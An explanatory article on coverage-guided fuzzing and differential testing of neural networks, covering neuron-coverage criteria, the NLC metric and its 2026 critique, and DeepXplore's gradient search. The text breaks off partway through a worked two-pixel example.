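# Coverage-guided fuzzing and gradient-based differential testing of neural networks

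## Software fuzzing, neural networks and the problem of unlabelled tests

Coverage-guided fuzzing and differential testing help engineers find faults in software without writing every test by hand. Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically altered inputs. In coverage-guided fuzzing, when an altered input exercises part of the program that no earlier input exercised, the fuzzer keeps that input and alters it further. Differential testing means giving the same input to systems that should do the same thing and treating a difference in their outputs as a sign of a fault. Engineers had long used both methods on ordinary software such as compilers and document viewers. From 2017 on, researchers adapted them to neural networks, the trained models behind image recognition, self-driving cars and, later, chatbots.

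Adapting fuzzing to neural networks took some work because fuzzing relies on two properties of ordinary programs that neural networks mostly lack. In an ordinary program, different inputs run different parts of the code, and many serious faults cause a crash.

### The fuzzing loop

The tools for neural networks borrow from two fuzzers in particular: Michal Zalewski's *american fuzzy lop* (AFL), which dates from 2013, and *libFuzzer*, which comes with the LLVM compiler tools. Both normally test a copy of the program compiled with extra instructions that record which parts of the code run.

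The tester supplies a few sample inputs, called seeds, which form the initial corpus, the set of inputs that the fuzzer keeps for further alteration. *Afl Fuzz Approach*, from the manual of AFL's present-day successor AFL++, describes the loop that follows. The fuzzer takes an input from the corpus and trims it to the smallest size that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. It then makes many altered copies, by flipping bits, adding small integers, deleting or duplicating blocks, or splicing two inputs together, and runs the program on each copy. If a copy causes a jump between pieces of code that the fuzzer has not recorded before, the fuzzer adds the copy to the corpus. It then moves on to the next input. The loop has no set end point, and runs of days or weeks are normal.

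A toy example in the libFuzzer documentation shows how keeping such inputs can make the search far shorter. The program crashes only if its input begins with the three characters "HI!", which it checks one at a time. Random guessing would produce the right three bytes about once in 16.8 million attempts (256³). But an input that merely begins with "H" passes the first check and reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it and then needs to find only the "I" to make further progress. In the run that LLVM prints, which started with no seeds, the crash came shortly after attempt 1,832. Coverage doesn't explain all of this speedup, since libFuzzer by default also watches the values that a program compares, but both kinds of feedback let the fuzzer build on partial progress.

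In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski ran AFL on a program that expected a JPEG image, with a text file containing the word "hello" as the only seed. Changing the first byte to the value that opens every JPEG file made no important difference to the error message, but it sent the program down a slightly different path, so AFL kept the change. It found the second byte almost at once. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, it had produced a valid image, blank and grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. In the same post, Zalewski explains that this method fails when a program compares a long password in a single operation. A guess with half the letters right then runs exactly the same code as a guess with none right, so the fuzzer cannot detect partial progress.

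Recognising a fault is the easy part of fuzzing, because nobody has to know what the program should have printed. AFL++ files an input under "crashes" when it makes the program receive a fatal signal from the operating system, and under "hangs" when the program overruns a time limit, by default at least one second. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source projects on this basis. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) credits it with finding tens of thousands of bugs since 2016 and with a "near-zero false positive rate". Kilian and Ingram work for Google, but the low rate is easy to believe because the evidence for each bug is an input that crashes the program. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes serious vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz missed in projects it had been fuzzing for years.

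### Neurons, layers and two kinds of gradient

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small, similar units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, whose output is the neuron's activation for that input. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

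Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixel values and the last produces one score per class; the class with the highest score is the predicted label. The layers in between are the hidden layers. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested networks of very different sizes, including a handwritten-digit classifier with 52 neurons and a classifier of general photographs with 94,059.

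The network's weights are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) explain in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* that the training procedure starts from labelled examples, measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The direction of each adjustment comes from a gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast a quantity changes with each variable it depends on.

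A neural network's output has one gradient with respect to its weights and another with respect to its input. Training changes the weights while the examples stay fixed, whereas testing uses the less familiar input gradient to search for a revealing input while the weights stay fixed. Consider a single ReLU neuron with two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and no bias. On the input (3, 1), it outputs 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. The gradient of that output with respect to the weights is the input, (3, 1), and the gradient with respect to the input is the weight vector, (2, −1). Adding 0.1 times (2, −1) to the input changes it to (3.2, 0.9) and raises the output from 5 to 5.5.

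In a deep network, the calculation uses the chain rule to work backwards layer by layer until it reaches the input. It works for a neuron in any layer, and for an image it yields one number per pixel value. It also takes far less time than training. Pei and colleagues report that training VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, takes up to seven days on one graphics processor, while computing a prediction and its input gradient for a single image takes about 120 milliseconds.

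Input gradients were already notorious by then for their use in making adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model that was right on the original gets them wrong. Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and others had shown from 2014 on how to make them. One way is to follow the input gradient towards a lower score for the correct class, while keeping the change too small for a person to see. Nobody has to label the new input, because a picture that looks the same still shows the same thing. Pei and colleagues objected that this limits the search to changes too small to see. Once a change is visible, somebody has to check that the old label still holds.

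### Why code coverage gives no guidance

Suppose a tester uses AFL to fuzz the program that runs an image classifier. The program multiplies the pixel values by a matrix of weights, applies the non-linear function, multiplies by the next matrix, and so on to the last layer. These steps are the same for a cat, a lorry or random noise; only the numbers differ, and code coverage does not measure them.

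Pei and colleagues measured code and neuron coverage in fifteen networks for images, driving and malware detection. In most of them, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Ten inputs were enough for full code coverage in all fifteen. They counted lines of Python, so the result may not hold for the underlying numerical libraries, where most of the arithmetic happens. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, give a reason to expect little from code coverage there too. The library code may contain many branches, but many of them depend on matrix sizes, which the network's design fixes, so the path through the code is mostly independent of the input's values.

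This makes the fuzzing loop almost useless, because the first seed achieves nearly all the possible coverage. Hardly any altered image counts as new, so the corpus stays almost unchanged and the fuzzer is again choosing inputs without guidance. Any replacement signal has to come from the activations. The first candidate was neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one input in the test suite.

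### The oracle problem

Even a perfect coverage signal would only help to produce varied inputs. Testers would still need a way to decide whether the output on each one is wrong. They call this an oracle, and the difficulty of getting one is the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term "oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. It calls a crash an implicit oracle because a crash counts as a fault in practically any program.

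A classifier that labels a dog as a cat does not crash. It returns a well-formed answer in the usual time, and nothing in the answer shows that the label is wrong. Some other errors are visible in the output, such as a failed calculation that yields "not a number", which Odena and Goodfellow searched for.

The traditional oracle for a classifier is a person who labels the test data. Ben Braiek and Khomh call manual labelling very expensive, slow and prone to error. Some labelling tasks are difficult even for experts, and a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it. Automatic generation makes the shortage of labels acute, because one graphics processor, at 120 milliseconds an image, can produce 30,000 unlabelled images in an hour.

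Differential testing is one way to test networks without labels. If several networks do the same task, the tester can run them all on an unlabelled input and check whether their outputs disagree. Testers had already used the idea on C compilers, Java virtual machines and PDF viewers, where independent teams write competing programs to the same specification. William McKeeman's article *Differential testing for software* dates from 1998.

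In the same year, *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a method that needs only one program. The tester starts from a case whose output looks correct and derives a second case whose output must stand in a known relation to the first, called a metamorphic relation. One of the paper's examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network of two-way roads. On a large map it is hard to check that a path is the shortest, but the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so a program that returns two different distances has a fault. Writing a metamorphic relation takes knowledge of the subject, and the relation has to be true. The one in this example does not hold if the map has one-way streets.

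For image models, the relations describe changes that should not affect the output. For example, slightly darkening an image should not change its label. One of the driving networks in the DeepXplore experiments violated this kind of relation when it correctly steered left on a photograph of a bend but steered right, into the guardrail, on a darker version. Adversarial examples also violate a relation of this kind, that an invisible change should not alter the label.

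### What a disagreement proves

Suppose two classifiers, f and g, receive the same input x, which has exactly one correct label, y. If f(x) and g(x) differ, they cannot both equal y, so at least one of the models is wrong. The disagreement does not show which one, and both may be wrong, as when one outputs "cat" and the other "fox" for a picture of a dog.

Adding models helps only to a limited extent. If n models answer and the largest group that agrees has m members, at least n − m models are wrong. When three models split two against one, at least one is wrong, but two are wrong if the odd one out is right. Pei and colleagues used majority votes to label inputs for retraining, on the stated assumption that the majority is more likely to be correct. That assumption may be reasonable, but a vote is weaker evidence than a label from someone who knows the answer.

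The argument holds only if x is a valid input, meaning one that belongs to the task and still has a clear right answer. Automatic changes can make an input invalid without any warning. If a fuzzer smears a handwritten 4 until it could equally be a 9 and two models read it differently, the tester learns nothing about their quality from the disagreement. Some tasks have no single right answer. A steering network outputs an angle, and a range of angles will keep the car on the road. Two networks will rarely output exactly the same angle, so the tester has to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement.

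Differential testing also misses errors when f(x) and g(x) are equal and both wrong, because there is no disagreement to find. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem because most networks are built and trained independently. I would not rely on that argument for their own experiments, where the three digit classifiers belonged to one family of designs and learned from the same 60,000 images. Researchers later measured shared errors directly in large language models. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. As a check on a pair of models, and on valid inputs only, differential testing is complete, because two right answers always match, but not sound, because two identical wrong answers also match. As a check on one particular model it is neither, since a correct model is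 flagged whenever its partner is wrong. Metamorphic relations behave in much the same way, but they compare one model's outputs on two inputs. A broken relation means that at least one of the outputs is wrong, and a model that makes the same mistake on both inputs passes the test.

### The four tools

Four tools from 2017 to 2019 combine these pieces in different ways. DeepXplore (2017), by Pei and colleagues, uses input gradients to search for images on which several networks disagree and which also activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. DLFuzz (2018) also uses gradients but needs only one network, comparing its output on the altered image with its output on the original. TensorFuzz (2018), by Odena and Goodfellow, is the closest of the four to AFL. It alters inputs at random and keeps those whose activations are far from any already stored. DeepHunter (2019) also makes random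 alterations, but limits them to changes that should preserve an image's label. It offers several coverage criteria, which are rules for turning a network's activations into a coverage score.

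## How coverage is measured inside a neural network

Code coverage cannot guide a fuzzer through a neural network, so testers measure coverage from the network's activations instead. A line of code either runs or doesn't, but activations are continuous numbers, so testers have to choose which differences between them count as new. Coverage no longer guides the search if that choice is so coarse that a few inputs reach full coverage, or so fine that almost every input counts as new and the fuzzer keeps nearly all of them.

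### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues made the simplest choice in DeepXplore. Neuron coverage (NC) depends only on whether each neuron's output ever exceeds a threshold t. For a suite T and a set of neurons N:

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

The formula in their paper has "for all x in T" where this one has "for at least one". That must be a slip, because in the text they count a neuron as covered if its output passes the threshold for at least one input. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, also define the measure with "there exists". Under the printed formula, adding a test could lower the score but never raise it.

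For example, a layer of four neurons might output (0, 2, 0.5, 1) on input A and (3, 0, 0.2, 1) on input B. With a threshold of 0, A activates neurons 2, 3 and 4, and B activates neurons 1, 3 and 4. Together they activate all four, so NC is 4/4. The printed formula would give 2/4, since only neurons 3 and 4 exceed 0 on both inputs.

Layers' outputs often have different numerical ranges, so one threshold may not suit all of them. Pei and colleagues therefore rescale each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1, using (out − min)/(max − min), where min and max are the smallest and largest outputs among the layer's neurons on the current input. The outputs for input A become (0, 1, 0.25, 0.5), and those for input B become (1, 0, 0.07, 0.33). At a threshold of 0.75, only neurons 1 and 2 are now covered, and NC falls to 2/4.

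Rescaling also changes what the score means. Neuron 4 outputs 1 on both inputs, but its scaled value drops from 0.5 to 0.33 because another neuron in the layer became more active. With a high threshold, NC therefore measures whether a neuron was ever among the most active in its layer, rather than whether it was active at all.

The argument for NC is that different neurons respond to different features, so a suite that activates more neurons exercises more of what the network has learned. Pei and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with 268 neurons, using 100 pairs of images of the same digit and 100 pairs of different digits. On average, an image activated about 84 neurons, and two images shared 74 of them if they showed the same digit but only 46 if they showed different digits. A pair of different digits therefore covers about 121 neurons and a pair of the same digit about 94,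 so NC is higher for more varied inputs, at least while the suite is very small.

### How quickly neuron coverage runs out

Sun, Huang and colleagues objected in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a few inputs are enough to reach 100% NC. Odena and Goodfellow cite that work's finding that 25 randomly selected images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, bring NC close to 100%. After this saturation, the score can't guide the fuzzer, because the fuzzer can no longer find an input that raises it. Ben Braiek and Khomh add that test suites with full NC still missed several of the model's errors.

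The DeepXplore paper reports very different measurements. Ten randomly chosen inputs gave at most 33.1% coverage on three classifiers of handwritten digits, and between 0.3% and 1.5% on three large classifiers of general photographs. Even the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on the digit classifiers.

Most of the gap probably comes from the threshold. Sun and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its output was positive, while Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 after rescaling. If a neuron is active on one image in five, the chance that none of 25 random images activates it is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%. If a stricter threshold makes the same neuron count as active on only one image in fifty, that chance rises to about 60%.

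A high threshold delays saturation, but some neurons may then be impossible to activate with any legible digit. In the smallest digit classifier, 42% of the neurons never passed 0.75 on any of the 10,000 test images. A fuzzer that tries to activate neurons no legible digit can reach will produce images that no longer show a digit. At a low threshold of 0.2, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) report in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, the training images can give an image classifier 100% NC before testing begins. No intermediate threshold is obviously right.

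### Finer divisions of a neuron's range

NC treats an output of 0.1 and an output of 50 alike if both are over the threshold. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed five criteria that use more information about neurons' outputs. Three of them are based on the range between each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data.

For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections. The score is the number of sections that the suite's outputs fall into, divided by k times the number of neurons. Suppose all four neurons in the example had a training range of 0 to 4, and k is 4. Neuron 1 outputs 0 and 3, and neuron 2 outputs 2 and 0, so each covers two sections. Neuron 3 outputs 0.5 and 0.2, which are both in its lowest section, and neuron 4 outputs 1 both times, so each covers one. The two inputs therefore cover 6 of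 the 16 sections, although they reached full NC at threshold 0.

Boundary coverage is the share of regions outside the neurons' training ranges that the test suite reaches. Each neuron has two such regions, one above its highest training value and one below its lowest. No output in the example leaves the range from 0 to 4, so boundary coverage is 0/8. Strong activation coverage counts only the upper regions, so it is 0/4. If a third input made neuron 1 output 4.5, the scores would become 1/8 and 1/4. A ReLU neuron cannot output less than 0, so if its lowest training value was 0, no input can reach its lower region. Boundary coverage for four such neurons therefore cannot exceed 4/8.

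The remaining two criteria rank the neurons in each layer by how active they are. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one input. In the example, neuron 2 ranks first on A and neuron 1 ranks first on B, so top-1 coverage is 2/4. Neuron 4 ranks second on both, so top-2 coverage is 3/4. A top-k pattern is the combination of top-k neurons across all layers for one input, and the score is the number of different patterns the suite produces.

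On the MNIST test images, the smallest digit classifier reached 64.5% k-multisection coverage with 1,000 sections per neuron and 37.3% with 10,000. Such percentages can be misleading because each input can fall into only one section per neuron, so a suite of n inputs can score at most n/k, where k is the number of sections per neuron. Ma and colleagues tested two large photograph classifiers with 5,000 images and 10,000 sections, which limits the score to 50% however varied the images are. The classifiers reached 13.5% and 22.8%, which look less poor when compared with 50% than with 100%.

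Top-k patterns have the opposite weakness to NC. On the photograph classifiers, 5,000 images produced 4,999 different patterns, even with k set to 1. Almost any new photograph counts as new coverage, so the measure would give a fuzzer little basis for choosing one altered image over another.

Ma and colleagues also added adversarial examples to the test images and found that most coverage scores rose. On one photograph classifier, strong activation coverage rose from 4.7% to 13.1%. They took this as a sign that higher coverage means a better chance of exposing defects. But the combined suites were twice as large as the originals, so the extra tests alone may explain some of the increase. Later experiments examined the link between coverage and faults more directly.

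### Connections between neurons

Apart from top-k patterns, all the criteria so far score neurons one at a time, but a network's output depends on combinations of neurons. With 52 ReLU neurons, each either on or off, there are up to 2⁵² patterns, or about 4.5 quadrillion, though many of them may be impossible. Safety coverage requires a test for every achievable pattern, which is far too many to be practical. Sun and colleagues looked for a criterion stricter than NC but less demanding than safety coverage.

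Some coverage criteria for neural networks borrow from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a method that NASA developed and that avionics software guidance uses for the most critical programs. Suppose a program evaluates the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4), which has three conditions. The tests must make the decision both true and false, and must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For example, when b ≠ 0 and c ≠ 4, the decision is true if a > 3 and false otherwise, so two tests that differ only in a can show the effect of the condition on a.

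In sign-sign coverage, a neuron in one layer plays the part of the condition and a neuron in the next layer plays the part of the decision. The sign is that of the neuron's weighted sum before the ReLU, with 0 counted as positive. Two inputs together cover the pair of neurons if three things hold:

- the condition neuron has a different sign on the two inputs;
- every other neuron in its layer keeps the same sign;
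- the decision neuron has a different sign on the two inputs.

The score is the share of such neuron pairs, in adjacent layers, for which the suite contains two suitable inputs. Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full NC at threshold 0, because a decision neuron that changes sign between two inputs must be on for one of them. Full NC does not guarantee full sign-sign coverage, so sign-sign coverage is the stricter criterion.

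A small network in the paper illustrates the check and a weakness in it. Three neurons in one layer have weighted sums (0.4, 0, −0.1) on one input and (−1, 2, −1) on another. Only the first neuron changes sign, since 0 counts as positive. A neuron in the next layer has incoming weights (2, −7, 1), so its sum is 2·0.4 = 0.8 on the first input and −7·2 = −14 on the second. It also changes sign, so the pair of neurons counts as covered. But the −14 comes entirely from the second neuron, whose activation rose from 0 to 2 without a change of sign. If only the first neuron had switched off, the sum would have been 0 and its sign would not have changed. The two inputs therefore satisfy the definition without showing that the first neuron caused the change. Sun and colleagues also define three related criteria that replace one or both sign changes with a change in value, and the tester must choose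 how large that change has to be.

Suitable pairs of inputs rarely turn up by chance, so Sun and colleagues compute them. Once the on–off pattern of a ReLU network is fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can find a nearby input that changes the required signs. On ten small digit classifiers, this method achieved sign-sign coverage of 86.7% to 100%. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the resulting test pairs were adversarial examples.

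Causality-aware coverage also scores the connections between neurons, but it uses statistics over the whole test suite instead of pairs of inputs. As *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the metric treats the network as a graph with an edge for each connection. The score is the share of edges that a statistical test can recover from the activations on the test suite.

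Neurons in the same layer often rise and fall together. If neuron x feeds into neuron y and the two are correlated, the cause may be another neuron that feeds into y and happens to move with x. The method therefore weakens each of the other neurons in proportion to its covariance with x. If two other neurons have covariances of 3 and 1 with x, their shares of the total are 0.75 and 0.25, and the method multiplies their outputs by 0.25 and 0.75 respectively. It then recomputes y from the weakened outputs and tests whether the result still depends on x. If it does, the suite has covered the edge from x to y.

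This comes closer than sign-sign coverage to separating one neuron's influence from its neighbours'. But no single input can cover an edge, because the statistical test needs evidence from many inputs. A larger suite also gives the test more power to detect weak influences, so part of the score may reflect the number of tests rather than their variety.

### Distance from the training data

An input can also count as new if the network behaves differently on it than on the training data. Jinhan Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) call this difference the input's surprise in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. The idea resembles TensorFuzz's distance check, but with the training data in place of the corpus. They consider a good test to be surprising but not too surprising, since an image of random static, for example, would be very surprising but of little use.

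*Machine Learning Testing* describes two ways to measure how surprising an input is to a network. One uses the training activations to estimate how likely it is that the network was trained on a similar input, and treats the input as surprising if that likelihood is low. The other measures the distance between the input's activations and those of the training examples. A later variant uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the training activations and the correlations between them.

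Surprise is a score for one input. To measure a test suite's coverage, the tester sets an upper limit on surprise and divides the range below it into equal buckets. With a limit of 10 and five buckets, three inputs with surprise values of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 fall into two buckets, so surprise coverage is 2/5. The limit stops outlandish inputs from counting toward coverage, but the tester has to choose both the limit and the number of buckets. Kim, Feldt and Yoo report that retraining on inputs sampled across the range of surprise improved accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. This shows that surprise can help select training data, but not that it measures how thoroughly a suite tests a network.

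### NLC: coverage from the spread of a layer's outputs

By 2021 there were about a dozen coverage criteria, and nearly all of them required the tester to set a threshold, a number of sections or a bucket size. Yuan and colleagues argued that these criteria were flawed because they divided continuous outputs into pieces and treated neurons as separate units, even though the neurons in a layer work together. They set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion.

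Four of the requirements concern the activations. A criterion should describe a neuron's continuous output precisely, capture correlations between neurons, reflect how a layer's outputs are distributed, and distinguish dense regions of that distribution from sparse ones. The other four are practical. The criterion should be able to use knowledge from the training data, run as matrix operations on modern hardware, update with little computation when a new test arrives, and have no settings to tune. Yuan and colleagues judged that no earlier criterion met all eight requirements and that their own, Neural Coverage (NLC), did. This is not strong evidence for NLC, since they wrote both the requirements and the criterion.

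NLC is built on variance and covariance. The variance of a neuron measures how widely its outputs spread over the test suite, and the covariance of two neurons measures how far they rise and fall together. For a layer of m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all m² variances and covariances and divides by m². The score of the network is the sum over its layers:

NLC = Σ over layers l of (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

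In the four-neuron example, neuron 1 outputs 0 and 3, so its variance is 2.25. The variances of neurons 2, 3 and 4 are 1, about 0.02 and 0. With the covariances included, the absolute values sum to about 7.02, and dividing by 16 gives 0.44. Neuron 4 adds nothing to the sum because its output never changed, although it counts as covered under NC at threshold 0.

To compare the criteria, Yuan and colleagues used test suites whose order of diversity they considered obvious. One was the ordinary test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the others, they made noisy copies of 100 of those photographs until they had either 10,000 or 100,000 images. They argued that a criterion that measures diversity should rank the real test set first and the 10,000 copies last. The table shows how much each suite increased coverage beyond that of the training data for one classifier.

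| Criterion | 10,000 real test images | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 (percentage points) | 2.15 | 4.54 | 2.52 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 (percentage points) | 8.52 | 28.37 | 26.96 |
| Boundary (percentage points) | 0 | 4.85 | 1.75 |
| Surprise, likelihood version (buckets) | 44 | 69 | 83 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Only NLC gave the expected order here, and it did so for all six combinations of image classifier and dataset and for a text classifier. The older criteria mostly gave higher scores to larger sets of images or to images less like the training data. Boundary coverage, for example, increased with noise but not with real photographs, which never pushed a neuron outside its training range.

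Yuan and colleagues then compared the test set with adversarial examples made from training images, because a suite full of errors should score higher. NLC rose by 1.0 for the test set and by 2.4 and 22.9 for two kinds of adversarial example, while NC rose less for both kinds than for the test set. Boundary coverage also ranked the adversarial examples above the test set, so they made another suite of 1,000 images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the prediction. With one of the two attack methods, boundary coverage still ranked these harmless images above the 10,000 test images. They concluded that boundary coverage was responding to the alteration rather than to the errors.

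Finally, they used each criterion to guide a fuzzer. The fuzzer guided by NLC kept 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 images, and the classifier mislabeled 8,716 of them. Random alteration gave 4,730 errors in 10,000 images. The fuzzer guided by k-multisection coverage kept no images, because nothing it tried raised the score. The comparison with random alteration is not quite even. The random fuzzer kept the first alteration it made without checking the size of the change, while the guided fuzzer checked the size and could try up to 50 alterations before keeping one.

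### The 2026 critique of NLC

In January 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argued in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC is not a coverage criterion in the usual sense. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped devise surprise adequacy, one of the methods NLC had outperformed. But their main objections are mathematical, so anyone can check them.

A coverage score should never fall when a tester adds a test, because the new test cannot undo what the earlier ones exercised. NC, k-multisection coverage and boundary coverage never fall, since a covered neuron or section stays covered, but variance can. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 and 2 on two tests, so the mean and variance are both 1. A third test with an output of 1 leaves the mean unchanged but reduces the variance by a third, to (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

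Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem, so they update the score only when a new test raises it. In the example, the third test then has no effect and the score stays at 1. But this rule makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the same three tests arrive in the order 0, 1, 2, the variance rises from 0 to 0.25 and then to 2/3, so the final score is 2/3 instead of 1.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of input order by shuffling the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and computing NLC 20 times for each of three classifiers. Depending on the classifier, the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.84% to 4.22% on CIFAR-10 and by 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. Shifts of that size would not reverse gaps of twofold or more, like those in the table, but they could easily change which of two similar suites scores higher. Ren and colleagues,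 who use the name NLC+ for a version that adds samples only when they increase the score, also warn that its results depend on input order.

NLC has no maximum either, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues did not try to set a maximum, since nobody can yet eliminate a network's errors, and advised developers to push the score as high as they can. Kim and colleagues agree that NLC can still be useful for guiding a test generator, although its tendency to fall is a drawback. A fuzzer only has to check whether the latest input added coverage. But an NLC of 400 is a poor measure of how thoroughly someone has tested a model, because the scale varies widely between models. In the diversity experiment, the real CIFAR-10 test images raised NLC by 1.03 on one classifier and by 403.95 on another.

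Summing over layers is another weakness of NLC. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every network they examined, so the total depends little on the other layers, which NLC was also meant to measure. Such an imbalance is likely because variances and covariances grow with the square of the activations, so a layer whose outputs are ten times larger contributes a hundred times as much. In a ReLU network, an engineer could multiply one layer's weights and biases by ten, divide the next layer's incoming weights by ten, and get exactly the same predictions but a very different NLC. Neither NC at threshold 0 nor k-multisection coverage would change, the latter because its sections scale with the outputs.

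Adding up absolute values also ignores which neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues give an example with three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In the first case, neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with each of the others. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2 and neuron 2 is uncorrelated with both. The sum is 16 in both cases. They suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the outputs spread over and is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. They admit that it is slower to compute and would not fix the other defects. The determinant is also zero if any neuron in the layer never varies, as with neuron 4 in the earlier example, and the whole layer would then score zero.

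Kim and colleagues also dispute the orderings that Yuan and colleagues treated as obvious. A suite made only of rare, difficult cases might expose many faults while leaving ordinary behaviour untested, so a suite that detects many faults need not have high coverage. They tested one of the assumed orderings with 101 mutants, versions of a model with deliberately introduced faults. The ordinary test images exposed 44 mutants, and images with adversarial changes that did not alter the original model's predictions exposed 46. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the altered images are not a weaker suite by definition.

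Their challenge to the diversity ordering is less convincing. They show that noisy copies of 100 well-chosen photographs can produce nearly the same average distribution of activations as the full test set, but two suites can match on that average even if one contains 100 different scenes and the other 10,000. Kim and colleagues raise no such objection to the fuzzing experiment, which they call properly designed. For future comparisons, they recommend using models with real or deliberately introduced faults, and suites that each contain the previous one, so that it is always clear which suite is stronger.

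## Gradient search for inputs on which networks disagree

A fuzzer that alters images at random may need many attempts before two networks disagree. DeepXplore instead uses the input gradient to calculate a change likely to make them disagree, and it tries to raise neuron coverage in the same search. Pei and colleagues argued that high coverage alone may reveal few errors, while a search for disagreements alone may keep finding the same fault in different forms.

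### How DeepXplore changes an image

The tester supplies unlabelled seeds and at least two trained networks that do the same task. DeepXplore takes a seed to which all the networks give the same label, c, and picks one network at random, j. The search tries to change that network's answer while the others keep theirs. In each round, DeepXplore also picks a neuron, n, that no saved test has activated. It then changes the image x so as to raise this quantity:

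J(x) = Σ over k ≠ j of Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to label c, and fₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n. J rises when network j gives c a lower probability, when the other networks give it a higher one, and when neuron n becomes more active.

DeepXplore calculates the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, edits the gradient so that only permitted changes remain, and adds s times the result to the image. It then runs all the networks again. If network j now gives a different label from the others, DeepXplore saves the image, updates its record of activated neurons and moves on to the next seed. Otherwise it repeats these steps on the altered image. It cycles through the seeds until neuron coverage reaches the tester's target.

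The tester also chooses four parameters. A larger λ₁ gives more weight to changing network j's answer and less to preserving the others'. With three networks and λ₁ = 1, for example, two terms push the image towards c and only one pushes it away. A larger λ₂ gives more weight to activating new neurons and less to finding disagreements. The step size s sets how far the image moves in each round. If s is too small, the search needs many rounds, and if it is too large, the image may jump back and forth across the point it should reach. A neuron counts as active if its output is above the threshold t. For images, Pei and colleagues used λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.1, s = 10 and t = 0.

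They also timed how long the search took to find its first disagreement at different settings. On the photograph classifiers, it took 9.3 seconds with a step size of 0.01, 1.06 seconds with a step size of 10 and 6.66 seconds with a step size of 100. On the digit classifiers, the smallest step was the fastest, at 0.19 seconds, so no single step size suits every network. Pei and colleagues call λ₂ = 0.5 the best value for all five kinds of data, but it was the smallest value in that comparison, and the search mostly slowed as λ₂ increased. The best value could therefore be below 0.5, and the trend suggests that the coverage term delays the first disagreement.

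The coverage term also has zero gradient for a ReLU neuron whose weighted sum is negative, because the neuron outputs 0 and a very small change to the image leaves the output at 0. At a threshold of 0, most uncovered ReLU neurons are likely to be in this state. The search can activate such a neuron only if the other terms happen to change the image in a way that makes the sum positive. At a higher threshold, the coverage term can still increase the output of a neuron that is above 0 but below the threshold.

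### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with values between 0 and 1. Network A's score for label c is 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2, and network B's is x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.2. Each network predicts c if its score is positive. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns a score z into a probability, so a positive score means a probability above one half.

The seed is (0.5, 0.5). Both networks score it 0.3, which gives c a probability of about 0.574, so they agree. Suppose DeepXplore picks B as the network whose answer should change. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, it has to raise σ(A's score) − σ(B's score).

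The slope of σ is p(1 − p), where p is the probability, so here it is 0.574 × 0.426, or about 0.244. The gradient is 0.244 · (2, 1) − 0.244 · (1, 2) = (0.244, −0.244). The search raises J by brightening the first pixel, which has the larger weight in A, and darkening the second, which has the larger weight in B. With a step size of 0.7, each pixel changes by about 0.171.

| | x₁ | x₂ | A's score | B's score |
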